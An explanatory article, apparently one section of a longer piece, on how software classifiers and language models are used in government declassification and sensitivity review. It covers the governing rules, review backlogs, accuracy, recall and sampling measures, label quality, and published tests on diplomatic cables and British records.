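# AI in declassification and government records review: accuracy, errors and human oversight

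## How government records are reviewed before release

In government records review, officials decide which records to keep, which of them the public may see, and which passages must be withheld when the rest of a record is released. Officials have long done this by reading the records themselves, but some agencies now give part of the reading to software trained on past decisions. The US State Department began using such software on a year of diplomatic cables in March 2023. In Perspectives on History (2023), the magazine of the American Historical Association, Jeffery Charlston, chief of the department's Systematic Review Program Division, called it the first use of machine learning in an American declassification programme.

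A reviewer can wrongly release information that should have stayed protected, such as the name of an informant, or wrongly withhold information that the public should have had. American officials use the term "declassification review" for deciding whether a classified record can lose its protection or must keep it under a stated exemption, a legal ground for withholding. The British term, "sensitivity review", is broader and covers any record, classified or not, that may hold information unfit for release.

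An executive order governs most of the American system, so a president can change the rules without Congress. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. President Obama signed the current order, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees classification, publishes the text. The order was still in force in the second half of 2026. That August, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, described it in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the classification rules, and none of the notices that ISOO lists up to November 2026 announces an amendment or a successor.

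### One cable's route to release

Take an invented example: a cable marked Secret that a US embassy sent to Washington in March 2001. It reports a talk with the country's foreign minister, names a local informant, and repeats one paragraph of CIA reporting. The Secret marking means that an official judged that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security. (Confidential requires only "damage", and Top Secret "exceptionally grave damage".)

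If the cable has permanent historical value, section 3.3 of the order applies, and the default is release. Such records lose their classification on 31 December of the year they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". For this cable the date is 31 December 2026. Reviewers therefore spend their time looking for exceptions before the deadline. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) points out that the same date is approaching for records of the September 11 attacks.

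The State Department's reviewers work through a year's cables at about the time they turn 25; they finished those of 1995 in 2020. They look for nine kinds of information. An agency head may exempt information whose release would:

- reveal a human intelligence source or impair a working intelligence method;
- assist in making weapons of mass destruction;
- impair US code-making and code-breaking;
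- impair the use of advanced technology in a US weapon system;
- reveal war plans that remain in effect;
- cause serious harm to foreign relations or to diplomacy still under way;
- impair the protection of the president and other officials;
- seriously impair emergency plans or expose current weaknesses in infrastructure;
- violate a statute or treaty that forbids release at 25 years.

This test is stricter than the one behind the original marking. Release must "clearly and demonstrably be expected" to have one of these effects, whereas the embassy official in 2001 needed only a reasonable expectation of damage, so the old Secret stamp is weak evidence about what to do now. The informant's name plainly meets the test. The talk with the foreign minister is harder to judge because it depends on whether disclosure would seriously harm relations today, which reviewers cannot determine from a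 cable written in 2001.

An agency that wants to exempt information from automatic declassification must notify the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials and experts, at least a year before the deadline. It must specify what information it wants to protect, why, and until when. The panel can refuse, and the agency can then appeal to the president. Once the panel has approved a guide, reviewers can use it to apply the exemptions, as the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains. Most exempt information opens within 50 years, but the identity of a human source can stay closed for longer.

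The State Department cannot decide on its own to release the CIA paragraph. The agency that classified a piece of intelligence has authority over it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. The reviewer therefore marks the cable for referral, which means sending a record to another agency because it contains that agency's information. The reviewer must identify the paragraph before the 25-year date, but the referral can come later, after the State Department has transferred the cable to the National Archives. The National Declassification Center there, which the 2009 order created, sends the cable to the CIA on a schedule the Center sets. If the CIA gives no final answer within a year, its information in the cable is automatically declassified.

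ISOO also tries to prevent needless referrals. Its *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) announced new guidance on what historical information other agencies should and should not refer to the State Department. A notice in August listed the agencies eligible to receive referrals at 25, 50 and 75 years.

Critics blame the referral system itself. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), describes an endless loop in which the Archives sends a file back to the agency that wrote it, that agency sends portions to others, and the release stalls for decades. The one-year limit does not fully answer her criticism, because the clock starts only when the Center makes the referral. Section 3.6, which covers referrals that arise from public requests, has no similar default.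 Harper also writes that the Archives lacks authority to declassify other agencies' records. The order does let the Archivist declassify records in the Archives' custody, but only in line with the agencies' own guides and agreements, so in practice she is close to right.

Once every agency has answered, the National Declassification Center adds the records to a public list. Its *NDC Release Lists* (2026) show 98 entries that completed the process between 12 November and 31 December 2025, among them files of the US embassy in Phnom Penh and films about the Nike Hercules missile. Some declassified series still carry privacy or law-enforcement restrictions, and staff may have to screen them again before a researcher can see them.

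A researcher who finds the informant's paragraph missing can request a mandatory declassification review, which requires the agency to review that record again, and can then appeal to the panel. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals pending in August 2026. ISOO attributes over half of them to agencies missing a deadline for a first response or a final decision. The panel's rulings bind the whole government, and agencies must add them to their guides. The correct decision for a given kind of passage can therefore change from one year to the next, which is a problem for software that learns from old decisions.

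### Freedom of information requests and the British route

A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) can bring the cable before a reviewer at any time, without a 25-year wait. The reviewer then goes through it line by line and redacts, or removes, the protected passages so that the rest can be released. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The statute's grounds for withholding extend well beyond national security. Common Dreams' *Congress Urged to Reject Pentagon Effort to 'Hide Unclassified Information'* lists the main ones as properly classified material, protected personal information, privileged internal communications, and records whose release could compromise law enforcement.

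Under FOIA, the embassy cable needs two checks. Someone with authority over the information must decide whether it still deserves classification, and someone must check the unclassified parts for personal details and similar material. Referral works as before. The agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists if its existence is itself classified. The statutory grounds for withholding can also change. In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for a new exemption covering some sensitive but unclassified information, a proposal that press-freedom groups oppose.

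British departments assess a record's value before its sensitivity. *AI Insights*, a government guide to managing old digital files updated in November 2025, describes a "digital heap" of more than two decades of shared drives, email accounts and document systems. For old material that never received a retention rule, *AI Insights* recommends a first review, known as appraisal, to remove what has no continuing use, preferably five to ten years after creation. A later review selects records of historical value for permanent preservation. The selected records then undergo sensitivity review, and the department must transfer them to the National Archives in London, or to another approved archive, within 20 years of their creation.

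Mistakes at the appraisal stage differ from mistakes about secrecy because a file wrongly discarded in its eighth year will never reach a sensitivity reviewer, and no later request can recover it. A British department may therefore use software for two separate purposes, finding worthless records and finding sensitive ones, and a tool that does the first well may be useless for the second.

### Why volume drives automation

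American reviewers were behind long before digital records arrived. James David (2013), in *The American Archivist*, reports that the programme that began in 1995 did not finish reviewing its material by the original deadline or by later ones, and that the 2009 order extended one deadline again. Paper backlogs remain, and an Air Force notice of August 2026 put one at about 140 million pages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

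Digital records add to the volume of material that needs review. In October 2023 Charlston said the State Department could review at most eight million pages a year, paper and electronic combined, and equated one terabyte with roughly six and a half million pages. He compared that capacity with the digital holdings of three presidential libraries. The last two columns below convert his figures into pages and into years of work at the department's full capacity.

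| Presidential library | Digital records | Approximate pages | Years at eight million pages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 4 terabytes | 26 million | 3 |
| George W. Bush | 80 terabytes | 520 million | 65 |
| Obama | 250 terabytes | 1.6 billion | 203 |

These figures are rough upper estimates. They include all the libraries' digital records, many of which were never classified or do not concern the State Department, and a terabyte of photographs holds far fewer pages than a terabyte of email. Even so, a tenth of the Obama total would occupy the department's reviewers for 20 years. Agencies across the government reviewed about 102 million pages in fiscal 2016 and declassified about 44 million of them, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). At that pace, the Obama records alone would take about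 16 years.

The cables are a smaller but more immediate problem. The State Department was reviewing somewhat over 100,000 a year in 2023, and Charlston estimates that it must review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. He reports that better working methods had already more than doubled the productivity of paper review, but argues that such gains cannot keep up. He has an interest in this conclusion because he runs the programme that adopted the new software, although the arithmetic does not depend on his role.

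An agency that falls behind on reviews has few lawful options. It can delay automatic declassification by up to five years for records in media that make review harder or more costly. After that, any records the agency has not exempted or marked for referral are automatically declassified under the order, even if no one has reviewed them.

### What the software does

The oldest tools are keyword rules. A reviewer writes a search such as "find any cable that contains the initials of an intelligence agency and, within ten words, the word *source* or *asset*", and the computer lists every match. These Boolean searches, which combine terms with *and*, *or* and *not*, have long helped the State Department reviewers described in *Perspectives on History* find passages that need referral. In Britain, FCDO Services, which works for the Foreign Office, developed a set of rules for each exemption in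 the Freedom of Information Act. Its system marks passages that may be sensitive and notes the relevant exemption. Anyone can read a rule and see why it produced a match, but a rule catches only the wording its author foresaw. The search above would miss "our friend in the ministry" and would flag a harmless sentence about a water source near an agency's office.

Data scientists train a classifier by giving it thousands of records together with the decisions that reviewers made on them. The program adjusts its internal weights until its output matches those decisions as closely as it can. It then scores each new record, perhaps from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning "almost certainly exempt". The agency chooses score thresholds for sorting the records. It might mark those below 0.1 for release and those above 0.9 for continued protection, and send the rest to a person. The State Department's classifier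 sorts cables into the same three groups, and its developers trained it on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. Charlston says the algorithm does not understand what it sorts. It reproduces past reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes, and needs new examples when new topics appear or old secrets are no longer sensitive.

A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, can work from instructions. An official gives it the exemptions, the relevant parts of a guide and the cable, and asks for a list of passages to redact, with an exemption and a reason for each. The model does not need past decisions to begin, although examples may help. A supervisor can check a stated reason more easily than a score alone. However, the reason is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at the proposal, and a wrong redaction can come with a persuasive explanation.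 The British guide warns that language models, like many trained classifiers, give answers that are probably right, and that some tolerance of error is necessary, as it is with people.

These tools also differ in how much text they judge at once. The State Department's classifier gives one answer for a whole cable. For the embassy cable of 2001, the correct answer is "contains exempt information", and if nobody does anything further, the minister's conversation stays closed along with the informant's name. The order points towards reviewing records in finer detail, since an agency head exempts "specific information" and, apart from certain approved file series, may not withhold a record because of its type. Passage-level tools such as the one at FCDO Services are closer to this approach, but they have many more chances to make a mistake. If a tool judges each of a cable's 40 sentences with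 99 per cent accuracy, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole cable right only about two times in three.

A tool also cannot always judge a passage in isolation. Removing the informant's name does little good if the next paragraph mentions "the minister's brother-in-law, who joined us on Tuesday". The order addresses a related problem by allowing officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals separately. A reviewer who reads the whole file may notice such connections, but software that receives one paragraph at a time cannot.

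An agency can use a classifier's scores as advice or let them trigger a release. It might use them only to decide which cables its staff read first, show each score to a reviewer as a recommendation, or release everything below a threshold and have people check a sample. The same software carries very different risks in each case, and the law makes a mistaken release much harder to correct than a mistaken withholding. After an authorised release, an agency can reclassify information only if its head approves in writing, document by document, and only if the agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Few documents on the internet would meet that condition. A wrongly withheld cable remains in the archive, where someone can still request it, though the wait may be long.

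Agencies do not always make clear which arrangement they use. Charlston writes that human experts exercise "final judgment" over the cables, but in the same article he credits the department with a willingness "even to surrender some direct human oversight".

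## What an accuracy figure can and cannot show

Suppose an agency lets software decide which of 100,000 records to release. The agency withholds every record the software flags and releases the rest. Suppose also that 5,000 of the records are truly sensitive, a prevalence of 5 per cent, and that someone knows the right answer for every record, which never happens in practice. Each record is then correctly withheld, wrongly withheld, correctly released or wrongly released.

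| | Truly sensitive | Not sensitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and withheld | 4,500 (correct withholding) | 9,500 (wrongful withholding) | 14,000 |
| Unflagged and released | 500 (wrongful release) | 85,500 (correct release) | 86,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the usual measures of performance are all ratios of counts like these:

- Accuracy is the share of all records that the system sorts correctly: (4,500 + 85,500) / 100,000 = 90 per cent.
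- Recall is the share of truly sensitive records that the system flags: 4,500 / 5,000 = 90 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless records that the system flags: 9,500 / 95,000 = 10 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged records that are truly sensitive: 4,500 / 14,000 = 32 per cent.
- The elusion rate is the share of unflagged records that are in fact sensitive: 500 / 86,000 = 0.58 per cent.

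A 90 per cent accuracy figure is not enough reason to approve a system, because the agency could score 95 per cent by switching the software off and releasing everything. It would be right about the 95,000 harmless records but would wrongly release 5,000 others, compared with 500 when using the software. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, a guide for lawyers who search for evidence with similar software, give the example of a collection in which 1 per cent of the documents matter. A review that finds none of them is 99 per cent accurate. Its elusion rate is also only 1 per cent, so they consider elusion equally uninformative on its own. In the invented collection, an elusion rate of only 0.58 per cent still means 500 wrongful releases among 86,000 records.

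The phrase "false positives" can also be ambiguous. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) reports that software trained on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s found 90 per cent of the classified ones with under 11 per cent false positives. The paper conflates precision with the false positive rate in its definitions, so the 11 per cent could be a share of the unclassified cables or of the flagged ones. In the invented collection, the figure would be 10 per cent under the first reading and 68 per cent under the second.

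### The same software on other records

Software can look much better or worse when the records change, even if it tells the two kinds apart equally well. The table below keeps recall at 90 per cent and the false positive rate at 10 per cent, and varies only the prevalence among 100,000 records.

| | 1% sensitive | 5% sensitive | 30% sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged records | 10,800 | 14,000 | 34,000 |
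| Precision | 8% | 32% | 79% |
| Wrongful releases | 100 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Elusion rate | 0.11% | 0.58% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of releasing everything | 99% | 95% | 70% |

With the same recall and false positive rate, 11 of every 12 flags are false when 1 per cent of records are sensitive, compared with about one in five when 30 per cent are. Staff who check flags at the lower prevalence will soon think poorly of the software. A developer who tests a tool on files with many sensitive records will therefore report higher precision than an agency can expect on routine administrative records. Elusion, the share of unflagged records that are sensitive, is lower on the routine records, which makes the tool look better there. In practice, recall and the false positive rate would also change between collections because their subjects and wording differ.

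The agency's choice of threshold, the score at which the software flags a record, matters as much. Lowering it raises recall but also adds harmless records to the flagged pile. At the extreme, a system that flags everything has perfect recall. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), a mathematical study of software that filters large collections, suggests that users first set a limit on what the filter may miss, then pick the version within that limit that sends the fewest records to reviewers.

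### How much a sample can establish

No agency knows the right answer for every record, so its staff must read some records and infer the rest. They may already be checking the flagged records, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that staff cannot infer the rest from these alone, however many they read. Two collections could have identical flagged records even if every unflagged record were harmless in one and sensitive in the other. Someone who read only the flagged records could not tell the two collections apart. An agency whose staff check every flag therefore learns the precision of its software but nothing about its wrongful releases.

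Souza and colleagues found a similar gap in the argument over Hillary Clinton's use of private email as Secretary of State. Government reviewers judged that 6.9 per cent of the messages they examined held classified information that she and her aides had failed to protect. Nobody reviewed the messages that Clinton and her aides had correctly kept on secure systems or had classified needlessly, so nobody could calculate their recall or precision in identifying classified information.

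Staff must therefore sample the unflagged records. Suppose they read *n* of them, chosen at random, and find nothing sensitive. If the true elusion rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean records in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers check a random sample of 3,000 unflagged records and find none that are sensitive, they can be 95 per cent confident that the elusion rate, the share of unflagged records that are sensitive, is no higher than 0.1 per cent. In a set of 86,000 unflagged records, up to 86 could still be wrongly released. If reviewers check only 100 and find none, the upper limit is about 3 per cent, or some 2,500 records. In the invented collection, where 500 of the unflagged records are sensitive, a sample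 of 100 would miss all of them more than half the time. Webber warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) that small samples of this kind can give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

Stronger assurance soon requires much more reading. To rule out ten or more sensitive records among the 86,000, staff would have to read about 22,300 and find no sensitive ones. To rule out even one, they would have to read 95 per cent of the pile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the amount of reading grows roughly in proportion to the size of the unflagged pile divided by the number of misses the agency wants to rule out. Adaptive sampling cannot avoid this growth unless the agency assumes something about where the missed records lie.

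Recall is harder to estimate than elusion because staff need to know how many sensitive records are in both piles. Lawyers have often relied on a standard sample instead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399, the sample size that gives an elusion estimate a margin of two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. That margin does not apply to recall, which is estimated only from the sensitive records in the sample. A random sample of 2,400 from the whole invented collection would contain about 120 sensitive records, giving a recall estimate with a margin of about five points either way. At 1 per cent prevalence, it would contain about 24, and the margin would be about 12 points.

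A simple random sample, in which every record has the same chance of selection, suits questions about the whole collection, such as the prevalence of sensitive records, but it will contain few examples of anything rare. To study particular groups, such as the unflagged records or the cables of one embassy, staff can draw a separate sample from each group. They have to weight the results of this stratified sample by group size before combining them. Suppose they find 129 sensitive records among 400 flagged ones and two among 400 unflagged ones. Without weighting, the software appears to have caught 129 of 131 sensitive records, a recall of 98 per cent. Scaling each result up to its full group gives an estimated 4,515 sensitive records caught and 430 missed, a recall of 91 per cent.

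Even the 91 per cent is shaky, since the estimate of what the software missed depends on two records. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 75 to 99 per cent. For this reason Grossman and Cormack take 1,600 of the 2,400 documents in their own recommended sample from the pile that the software excluded. They take 400 from the documents that human reviewers then accepted and 400 from those that the reviewers rejected. If all 1,600 are clean, they conclude that at most 0.23 per cent of the excluded pile is relevant. (The 3/*n* rule gives 0.19 per cent; they use a two-sided interval, which is a little more cautious.)

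They also recommend deliberately searching the excluded documents for the kinds that would matter most. In a declassification programme, that could mean searching the unflagged cables for the names of known informants. Such a search cannot give an error rate, because the searcher has chosen where to look, but it may reveal a whole class of records that the software misses and a random sample would be unlikely to include.

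Once staff have read a sample, they can use it to certify only the version of the software that existed before they read it. If developers study the misses and adjust the rules, they have fitted the new version to that sample and need a new sample to test it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply this requirement even when the developers learn only whether the old version passed. An agency that improves its tool every few months must therefore plan for staff to read a new sample each time.

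### Agreement with past reviewers

All these calculations assume that the person who reads the sample judges it correctly. Most tests score software against reference labels, which are usually decisions reviewers made in their ordinary work. A high score then means the software agrees with those reviewers. If they habitually withheld harmless records, software that does the same will score higher than software that correctly releases them.

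Souza and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked at their software's apparent mistakes. They had used the cables' markings, from unclassified to secret, as reference labels. Among the cables labelled unclassified that the software had rated most likely to be classified, they found hundreds that someone had entered wrongly in the database. One concerned Japanese sensitivities about US inspection of a nuclear site, and its own text showed that it had been confidential. In other cases an official had received a secret cable and sent it on to another post as unclassified. Another cable, which was unclassified, reported what a confidential informant had told US diplomats in Cyprus about the kidnapping of the president's son. Experts with security clearances told the researchers that cables like it would have been highly sensitive at the time.

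Souza and colleagues conclude that software cannot be more accurate than the consistency of its data allows, but their own examples suggest that this limit applies to the software's measured score rather than its actual accuracy. The software was right about the Japanese cable, but the test counted an error because the label was wrong. Software that has learned the general pattern may be more accurate than its score if the labelling mistakes are scattered. If the mistakes are systematic, the software will learn them and its score will be too high.

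Sometimes there may be no single right label. Grossman and Cormack call ground truth a "convenient fiction", and note that two competent teams typically agree on no more than about 70 per cent of the documents that either one marks as relevant. *SARA* (2024), which presents a collection of emails for testing search tools, describes an earlier project that based its sensitivity labels on two fictional people with different attitudes to risk. The same software could do well by one person's standards and badly by the other's.

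An agency can improve its labels by having a second reviewer judge a sample without seeing the software's output or the earlier decision. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, liken reviewers who can guess the expected answer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from questioners who knew the answer. The order of the documents can also give such cues, so staff should shuffle flagged and unflagged records together. A second review measures how often two people disagree, but does not show which of them is right.

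A second team of human reviewers can provide a fair standard for judging the software. In their 2020 guide, Grossman and Cormack propose that two teams independently label the same sample, one to provide the reference labels and the other as a control. If the software matches the reference team as well as the control team does, one can reasonably say that it performs as well as people. Grossman and Cormack knew of nobody who had tried this. Souza and colleagues ask for something similar, a double-blind test of how consistently officials classify and declassify, because without one there is no human error rate to compare with the software's.

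A panel of three reviewers can settle disagreements by vote, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the label. The vote cannot correct a mistake that all three make because they follow the same outdated guide. To save money, an agency may send the panel only the records on which the software and the original reviewer disagree, but this biases the result. The test has already counted each of those records as a software error, so the panel's rulings can raise the accuracy figure but not lower it, and the panel never sees the records on which the software and the reviewer made the same mistake. Adding a random sample of the records on which they agreed would expose some of those shared errors.

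Neither method deals with change over time. Souza and colleagues tested the software on a random selection of cables and trained it on the rest. Cables about the same negotiation can end up in both sets, which can raise the measured accuracy because the software has already seen the subject. An agency would use the software on records from years it was not trained on. Training on earlier years and testing on a later one is closer to that use, and it measures drift, the loss of accuracy as records and sensitivities change.

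A record's sensitivity can change over time. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) gives the example of the Brexit negotiations, which could make old British remarks about Europe more sensitive. A new law can have the same effect. Testing a tool on records from a later year than its training data is therefore the most realistic check on how it will behave in use, but the test labels usually come from the same office and the same guides as the training labels. To learn whether the tool is also correct, the agency would need a blind panel to label a sample from the later year.

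### Errors that do unequal harm

Even with perfect labels, a single score can hide the most important difference between two systems, which is how many sensitive records each would release. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. The system in the invented example has a precision of 32 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent, for an F1 of 47 per cent. A system with the two figures swapped would have the same F1 but would release about 3,400 sensitive records instead of 500. Its accuracy would also be higher, at 96 per cent, because it would wrongly withhold only about 180 records instead of 9,500.

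To choose between the two systems, an agency has to decide how many wrongful withholdings it would accept to prevent one wrongful release. The original system is better if that number is between about three and 171. Above 171, the agency would do better to ignore both systems and withhold everything. The number is a policy judgement, so no test can determine it. It also depends on how the agency works. If people read every flagged record before closing it, most of the 9,500 false flags take up reviewers' time but do not keep records from the public.

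Some researchers build such a judgement into the score. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) recommends a measure for search engines that rewards relevant results and deducts a penalty for each sensitive document returned. The recommended penalty equals the highest relevance score a list of results could earn. The paper also recommends reporting relevance and sensitivity separately, so readers who disagree with the penalty can reach a different verdict.

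A single penalty for all wrongful releases still averages over different harms. An informant's name would count the same as an official's old home telephone number, and a tool could reach 90 per cent recall by catching every telephone number and missing most of the informants. Grossman and Cormack make a similar point about lawsuits, where most relevant documents resemble one another and matter little. They argue that a review that misses the few unusual and important ones has failed, however high its recall. For declassification, recall under each exemption would be more useful than a single overall figure, though the sample for each exemption would have to be large enough to give a reliable estimate.

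### What litigation contributed

Many of these methods come from lawsuits, in which each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. To find them, lawyers use technology-assisted review, software that sorts documents by rules or by learning from human decisions. A 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron had already shown the need to measure such searches. Lawyers and paralegals searched the records of a train accident in the San Francisco area until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents. As Grossman and Cormack recount, they had found 20 per cent on average. Some 79 per cent of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and people often mistake high precision for high recall. An official who sees that most flagged documents contain genuine secrets could easily make the same mistake and assume that most of the secrets have been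 flagged.

From 2006 to 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran public trials in which teams searched the same documents for the same requests, and independent assessors supplied the labels. Keyword searches did poorly. Two technology-assisted methods did very well, but most of the others did worse or gave inconsistent results. Vendors still cited the trials in support of untested products. Grossman and Cormack (2013) set out common definitions in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* because lawyers were misusing the statistical terms. They have a commercial interest in the field, since they hold trademarks and a patent on methods they recommend, but their advice on measurement applies to those methods too.

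They also insist on measuring the whole process. If software flags 90 per cent of the sensitive records and reviewers correctly keep 80 per cent of those closed, the process protects only 72 per cent. In the invented collection, that would mean 1,400 wrongful releases, including 900 records that the software flagged but reviewers released. An agency that reported only the software's recall would leave out those 900.

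A miss has different consequences in declassification than in litigation. If a declassification programme overlooks a sensitive record, anyone in the world may read it, whereas lawyers who overlook a relevant document deprive the other side of a piece of evidence. McDonald and colleagues see a closer comparison in privilege review, the later stage at which lawyers, often senior ones, remove confidential communications with their client before handing documents over. A miss at that stage does disclose something, though normally to one opponent.

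The legal standard is also more forgiving in litigation. American court rules require a "reasonable inquiry" and take account of its cost and the stakes of the case. As a rule of thumb, Grossman and Cormack consider 70 per cent recall and 70 per cent precision, measured blind, consistent with an adequate search. If a collection held 5,000 sensitive records, 70 per cent recall would mean 1,500 wrongful releases, and an agency head could hardly defend them by citing the cost of finding those records. McDonald and colleagues accept that some sensitive documents will be released under any system, but stress that the public body remains legally accountable for its decisions.

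Legal software also has an easier task in one respect, because it usually learns from the same collection it then sorts for a single request. Declassification software has to apply past decisions to records from new years. In a lawsuit, the opposing party can challenge a poor search before a judge, but outsiders cannot draw a blind sample from records that are still closed. Souza and colleagues had to leave 410,539 cables out of their experiment because the government had released only the descriptive data and withheld the text.

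## Tests of classifiers on labelled records

To test review software, researchers need access to the text of records whose correct treatment somebody has already decided. The most useful records are still closed, so most researchers have used government records that were released or leaked, though a group at the University of Glasgow has worked on a closed collection that it cannot share. The choice affects what a score means, because a released record no longer needs protection, and a leaked cable usually carries only its author's marking, with no later decision about whether it could be opened.

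### Word weights and the 1970s cables

Most of the early tests used classifiers that count words. In training, the software gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in sensitive records and negative if it is more common in harmless ones. To score a new record, it multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum *s* to a number between 0 and 1:

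score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose "negotiations" has a weight of 1.2, "reservations" has −1.5, and the constant is −0.5. A cable that mentions negotiations twice and reservations once has a sum of 0.4 and a score of 0.60. This method is called logistic regression. A support vector machine, the other common choice, can also weight words, but it uses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups of training records. Neither method uses word order in its basic form, so "the minister criticised the ambassador" and "the ambassador criticised the minister" get the same score.

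Souza and colleagues combined seven classifiers, most of them simple ones of this sort, in a weighted vote. They used 981,083 State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 and took the original markings as labels. The software received the 15,000 most common words in the messages, along with each cable's subject line, keywords, subject codes, sender and recipient, and responsible office. The researchers divided the cables at random into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the parts until each had served as the test. This procedure is known as cross-validation. They ran it with four definitions of a secret:

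| Cables the software had to find | Share of cables tested | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential and Secret | 62% | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| Confidential and Secret | 34% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| Secret only | 6% | 62% | 80% | 97% |
| Confidential and Secret, with Limited Official Use cables removed from the test | 47% | 92% | 93% | 93% |

The paper's claim of under 11 per cent false positives comes from the first row, where the precision figure shows that 11 per cent of the flagged cables were unclassified. The software flagged 19 per cent of all unclassified cables, or about 70,000.

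The first row also counts Limited Official Use as classified, although the executive orders of the time did not define that marking. For Secret cables alone, the software missed 38 per cent, or roughly 23,700 messages. Its accuracy on that task was 97 per cent, only three points higher than if it had flagged nothing.

Some sensitive cables contain no sensitive words. Souza and colleagues reproduce one that an official had marked Secret. It contains a week's hotel booking in Egypt for two men and a promise that someone will meet them on arrival. The subject line mentions an earth station, but nothing in the message explains what was secret about the trip.

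### Missing and already released cables

The 981,083 cables remained after several rounds of selection. Archivists had first discarded large groups of routine records, such as visa and personnel records. Souza and colleagues then had to drop cables with blank fields, mostly ones without keywords, and 70 per cent of the cables without keywords were unclassified. As a result, 62 per cent of the test cables were classified, compared with half of all released cables. If the software's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, about 17 per cent of its flags would be false on the full released set, rather than 11 per cent. If only 5 per cent of records were sensitive, four in five flags would be false.

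The collection also lacks much of the most sensitive material. It has no Top Secret cables, and 22 per cent of Secret cables have lost their text, compared with 6.5 per cent of unclassified and Limited Official Use cables. The State Department lost some text when it moved the data between computer systems, and other messages were deliberately deleted. Only 38 per cent of cables with a special designation for the most senior officials' messages still have their text in the database. The database has almost nothing from the first half of December 1975, when President Ford and Henry Kissinger met President Suharto of Indonesia and discussed his plan to take East Timor.

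Souza and colleagues think they would probably have achieved higher accuracy with all the missing cables. That may be true for predicting the original markings, but declassification reviewers have to decide whether a cable can be released now. Every cable whose text the researchers used had already been released, so the right answer for all of them today is "release". Reviewers kept closed the 410,539 cables whose text the researchers could not obtain. Nearly three-quarters of those had been unclassified when they were sent, and many are closed because they contain personal information. Reviewers who relied on a tool that reproduced the 1970s markings perfectly would therefore have released almost 300,000 cables that were in fact withheld.

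### The Glasgow collection

McDonald and colleagues at Glasgow worked on a task closer to a reviewer's real one. They used 3,801 British government documents, of which 502, or 13 per cent, contained sensitive information about international relations, personal information, or both. These are two of the exemptions in the UK's Freedom of Information Act. They began in 2014 with a support vector machine that classified documents by weighting their words. They later added grammatical patterns, such as common sequences of nouns and verbs, and a measure of how close words are in meaning.

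The scores were modest. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Glasgow result as a balanced accuracy of 0.70 in a comparison of earlier work. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sensitive documents that the software flags and the share of harmless ones that it passes. Releasing every document would score 0.50. If both shares were 70 per cent, the software would miss about 150 of the 502 sensitive documents and flag about 990 harmless ones.

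This is well below the scores on diplomatic cables, but the tasks differ too much to rank the results. A cable's marking applies to the whole message and often follows from its subject, while a British document may be sensitive because of one sentence about one person. The Glasgow collection still contains sensitive material, so other researchers cannot obtain it to check the result or try a newer method on it.

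McDonald and colleagues kept to word-weight methods partly because a public body has to account for its decisions. With a linear classifier, they can trace a score back to the terms that contributed most and show those terms to a reviewer. They also warn that a classifier could wrongly learn to associate an ethnic group with terrorism, and a department might then close a disproportionate number of records about that group. The classifier's overall score would hide this error.

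### Internal advice, paragraph by paragraph

American researchers could publish both their records and their labels because they chose an exemption that expires. They used FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects an agency's internal deliberations, among other things. A passage qualifies only if it comes before the decision it concerns (predecisional) and gives advice or opinion rather than plain fact (deliberative). Similar advice in presidential records can stay closed for at most 12 years after a president leaves office, so the Clinton Library has put many examples online.

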